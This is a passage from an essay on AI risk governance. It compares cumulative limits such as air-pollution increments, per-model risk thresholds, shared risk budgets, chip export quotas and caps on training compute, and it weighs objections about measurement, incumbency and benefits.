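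For nitrogen dioxide, the national annual standard is about 100 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Most clean areas are allowed an increase of 25 above the baseline, and large national parks are allowed 2.5. An ordinary area with a baseline of 20 would therefore have a ceiling of 45. Two new power plants that each added 10 would bring the concentration to 40, and a third would bring it to 50, which is over the ceiling. The third company would have to design a cleaner plant or arrange for someone else to pollute less.

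The baseline usually dates from the first complete application for a large new source in the area after a date set in the rules. Later plants do not raise it, so a new plant cannot justify its emissions by pointing to those of earlier ones. Increases from traffic and small businesses after the baseline date also use up the allowance, even though nobody assesses each car. The national standard also applies, so an area with a baseline of 90 could rise only to 100.

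Even this system includes a marginal test. The Environmental Protection Agency has let permitting authorities treat a plant as not contributing to a violation if its predicted effect is below a very small threshold. This saves a great deal of modelling, but many plants just below the threshold could together exceed the remaining allowance. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down a version of the exemption for fine particles, after the agency conceded that the rule left authorities no discretion to require a cumulative analysis when they had evidence that a small source would cause a violation.

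The same method would work for an AI risk that assessors could measure. In the earlier example, attackers had a 2% chance of success with 2023 tools and a 4% chance with the strongest model available. If an authority had allowed an increase of 2 percentage points over the 2023 level, existing models would already have used up that allowance. The next model would add only 0.4 points, but the authority would refuse it unless its developer strengthened the safeguards or someone else reduced the risk.

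### A risk budget for AI models

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. Their example is a rule that AI must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They think risk thresholds are better justified in principle than capability thresholds, since a capability can be harmless if nobody is able or willing to misuse it. But estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, so they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

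For a danger that exists without AI, such as cyberattacks, they usually prefer a limit on the increase that AI causes, measured in absolute units, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. They also point out that nobody has settled whether the baseline should include current AI systems or the models that companies expect competitors to release.

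Koessler and colleagues explain why a threshold should be stricter when it covers a smaller part of the total risk. American space regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for three dangers of a rocket launch: falling debris, toxic gas and the blast. They later replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the three. Koessler and colleagues apply this reasoning to kinds of harm, but it also holds for developers. To keep the total the same, a limit on each model has to become stricter as the number of models grows.

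Suppose ten developers each have ten models in use, and each model has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%. Over a decade it is almost 10%. To keep the total annual risk at 1 in 10,000, each model's annual risk would have to be about 1 in a million.

Even that total might be too high. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. A 1% yearly chance of such an accident is 10,000 times the highest of these frequencies. The industries and their benefits differ, so these figures don't determine how much risk to accept from AI, but a developer could not defend a risk of 1 in 10,000 per model as normal practice in other industries.

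If each developer's ten models failed together or not at all, the hundred models would count as ten and the yearly risk would be about 0.1%. An authority would therefore have to decide how much of the budget a near-copy of an existing model uses.

A risk budget would also have to count models that stay in use. If the ten developers replace all their models every year, there are always a hundred in use. If they each publish the weights of ten new models a year and nobody deletes the old ones, there are 500 after five years, with a combined risk of almost 5% a year on the same assumptions. This overstates the total if attackers abandon old models for better ones. But an open model may use its share of the budget indefinitely, because its developer can't withdraw it as they could a closed model.

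For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* objects to judging open models by comparison with earlier releases, calling the practice a slippery slope and bad risk management. It also recommends that developers do more testing when the upper end of a model's estimated uplift is above the threshold. Applying the same caution to a shared budget would mean counting the upper end of each developer's estimate against the budget, which would reward careful measurement. A developer that narrowed its estimate from "between 1 and 10 in a million" to "between 1 and 3" would use less than a third as much of the budget.

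### Who would divide the budget

Someone would have to allocate the shares. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, but a national regulator can bind only developers within its jurisdiction. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list the build-up of risk across many developers as an unsolved problem. They assign it to developers, researchers, outside evaluators, standards bodies and intergovernmental bodies, but not to national regulators, who would have to refuse a release when the budget ran out.

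The choice of method matters most to companies that arrive late. Suppose ten developers split a yearly risk budget of 0.1% equally, at 0.01% each, and an eleventh company applies.

- If shares go to whoever applies first, the newcomer gets nothing, however safe or useful its model would be.
- If the authority divides the budget equally again, each company's share falls by about 9%, and the existing ones must improve their safeguards or withdraw a model.
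- If companies can sell their shares, the newcomer can buy one, provided it can afford the price and someone will sell.
- If the authority held back a tenth of the budget at the start, the newcomer can have that, but the next one faces the same problem.

American air permits usually follow the first method, although states can manage their allowances differently. Ireland has a ceiling for its electricity sector but has not divided it among data centres, and its courts have not required planners to treat the ceiling as a limit on each project.

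If shares of a risk budget expired after, say, two years, newcomers could compete for them regularly and no company would hold a permanent right to impose risk. Developers would object that they cannot plan a costly training run without knowing whether they will be allowed to release the model. An authority could partly address this objection by granting the share before training begins, on condition that the finished model passes its tests.

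### Quotas on chips

A compute quota doesn't require estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Governments can count advanced chips, most of which come from a few companies. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule, which divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy American chips largely without limit. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost entirely excluded. Most other countries each received a quota equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 2025 to 2027.

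At the speed and utilisation that the European Commission uses in its estimates, 50,000 H100s perform about 8 × 10^26 operations a year. A country that used its whole quota for one project could pass the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws within two months. Unlike a threshold for each model, the quota limited how many such projects the country could run.

The rule also exempted orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one customer from licensing and the national quota. Thirty such customers in one country could have bought about 51,000 chips a year, more than the three-year quota, through purchases that each looked small. Approved companies could build larger data centres, and governments that signed agreements with Washington could double their quotas.

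The rule never took full effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The second objection was to how the rule divided the quota, since a national quota is easier to defend to exempt countries than to those it limits.

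In January 2026 the department introduced a different kind of limit when it said it would consider exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. One condition was that the volume sent to China could not exceed half the volume of the same product shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers bought a million chips, Chinese customers could buy up to 500,000, and if American purchases doubled, so would the Chinese limit.

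This condition preserves a ratio between two countries but does not limit their total. It suits a government that wants to keep its own supply ahead of a rival's. Like any moving baseline, it does little to address concerns about the world's total computing power, because each increase on one side permits an increase on the other.

### Caps on training runs

Other proposals would make some training illegal. In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligent AI extremely dangerous, published a draft international agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing AI models. Owners of clusters with more computing power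 than 16 H100s would have to register them and accept inspection.

The 16-chip limit is meant to slow secret training. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations. But they could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 in about two weeks, so inspectors would find it harder to detect those smaller runs. Someone could also connect several unregistered clusters.

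Like the legal thresholds for each model, a cap on each training run does not limit the number of runs and becomes less effective as algorithms improve. MIRI's proposed agreement would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, including work on more efficient training. This ban would be the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect this kind of research.

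*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, proposes looser caps that also cover the use of AI, with limits of 10^27 FLOP on training and 10^20 FLOP a second on running a system. The second limit equals about 100,000 H100s at full speed. It would restrict well-funded users who get more capability from a finished model by running it for longer or in many copies, which training thresholds do not cover.

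A limit on everyone's combined compute would still let developers choose how to divide it among training runs. Suppose the world allowed 10^27 FLOP of training a year. Developers could use it for a hundred runs of 10^25 FLOP or a single run of 10^27. The single run is worse if danger comes mainly from the most capable model, but the hundred runs may be worse if it comes from many separate chances of an accident. An authority worried about both dangers would need to limit both the total and the size of the largest run.

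### Objections to limits on the total

The most serious objection to a risk budget is that nobody can measure the total risk well enough. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on pumps, valves and human mistakes, yet the NRC treats its numerical boundaries as approximate and examines applications more closely as they approach the limits. The 2018 revision of its guidance expanded the advice on uncertainty, including how to add up results for different hazards (NRC, 2018). AI developers have very little data on the accidents they fear most. If an estimate of 1% a year could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. A budget of 0.5% would be met at the low end and exceeded twentyfold at the high end.

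A strict budget would also reward developers who underestimate risk. A company that reported a risk of 1 in 100,000 per model instead of 1 in 10,000 could release ten times as many models. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing an estimate among several assessors. For example, one could judge how much a model helps an attacker obtain materials, and another how much it helps with releasing them. An assessor who doesn't know the other estimates finds it harder to produce the total the company wants. This reduces deliberate bias, but it would not correct a mistake that all the assessors shared.

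These problems are a strong reason not to let a single estimated total decide every release, but a weaker reason to ignore the total. The NRC's guide does not require a full calculation for very small changes, and an AI regulator could similarly demand more evidence when incidents or test results suggested that overall risk was already high. The regulator could also limit something countable, such as chips or the size of training runs, though the limit would sometimes stop harmless projects and miss dangerous ones.

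Another objection is that quotas protect incumbents. They do when the first companies to apply get permanent shares, and developers that already have powerful models would probably argue for such a system. Expiring or tradable shares reduce the advantage, although the richest companies could still outbid others. Marginal tests can also favor incumbents, since a company that launches one very capable model may fail the test while an incumbent reaches the same level through ten small releases.

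Critics also complain that caps ignore benefits. A strict cap can block a model that would help discover important medicines if companies with trivial products have already used up the budget. Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify higher thresholds, but comparing a scientific advance with the spread of disinformation is very difficult. Maritime regulators estimate the benefits of shipping from company revenue, a measure that would miss much of the value of scientific research. Tradable shares have the same flaw, because they go to whoever earns most from them.

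A new model could also reduce the total risk, for example by helping defenders repair software before criminals attack it, and a sensible budget would count such reductions. The NRC lets operators combine changes that raise risk with changes that lower it, but it does not let them offset a higher risk from fairly common accidents with improvements against very rare ones. An AI regulator might likewise refuse to let a developer offset a new biological danger with better protection against fraud, because the developer's record could otherwise look balanced while the most important risk grew.

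A country can cap only its own developers, so a worldwide limit needs agreement and inspection. MIRI's team concedes that the political will for its proposal does not yet exist. A national limit can still help if foreign companies add back less risk than it removes. Suppose AI causes a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and one country's developers account for 0.6 points of it. If that country halves its share and foreign companies then add 0.1 points, the total falls to 0.8%. If they add 0.3 points, the total stays at 1%. If they add more than that, which could happen if they are more reckless than the companies they replace, the total rises.

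Chip supply gives a few governments more influence than this calculation suggests. The United States could set quotas for most of the world without a treaty because so many buyers depended on American designs. But export quotas do not limit the exporting country itself, and the AI Diffusion rule put no cap on the total number of chips in the United States. A country has little reason to keep to its quota if it expects the exporter to go on building without one, and it would have a motive to develop its own chips instead.
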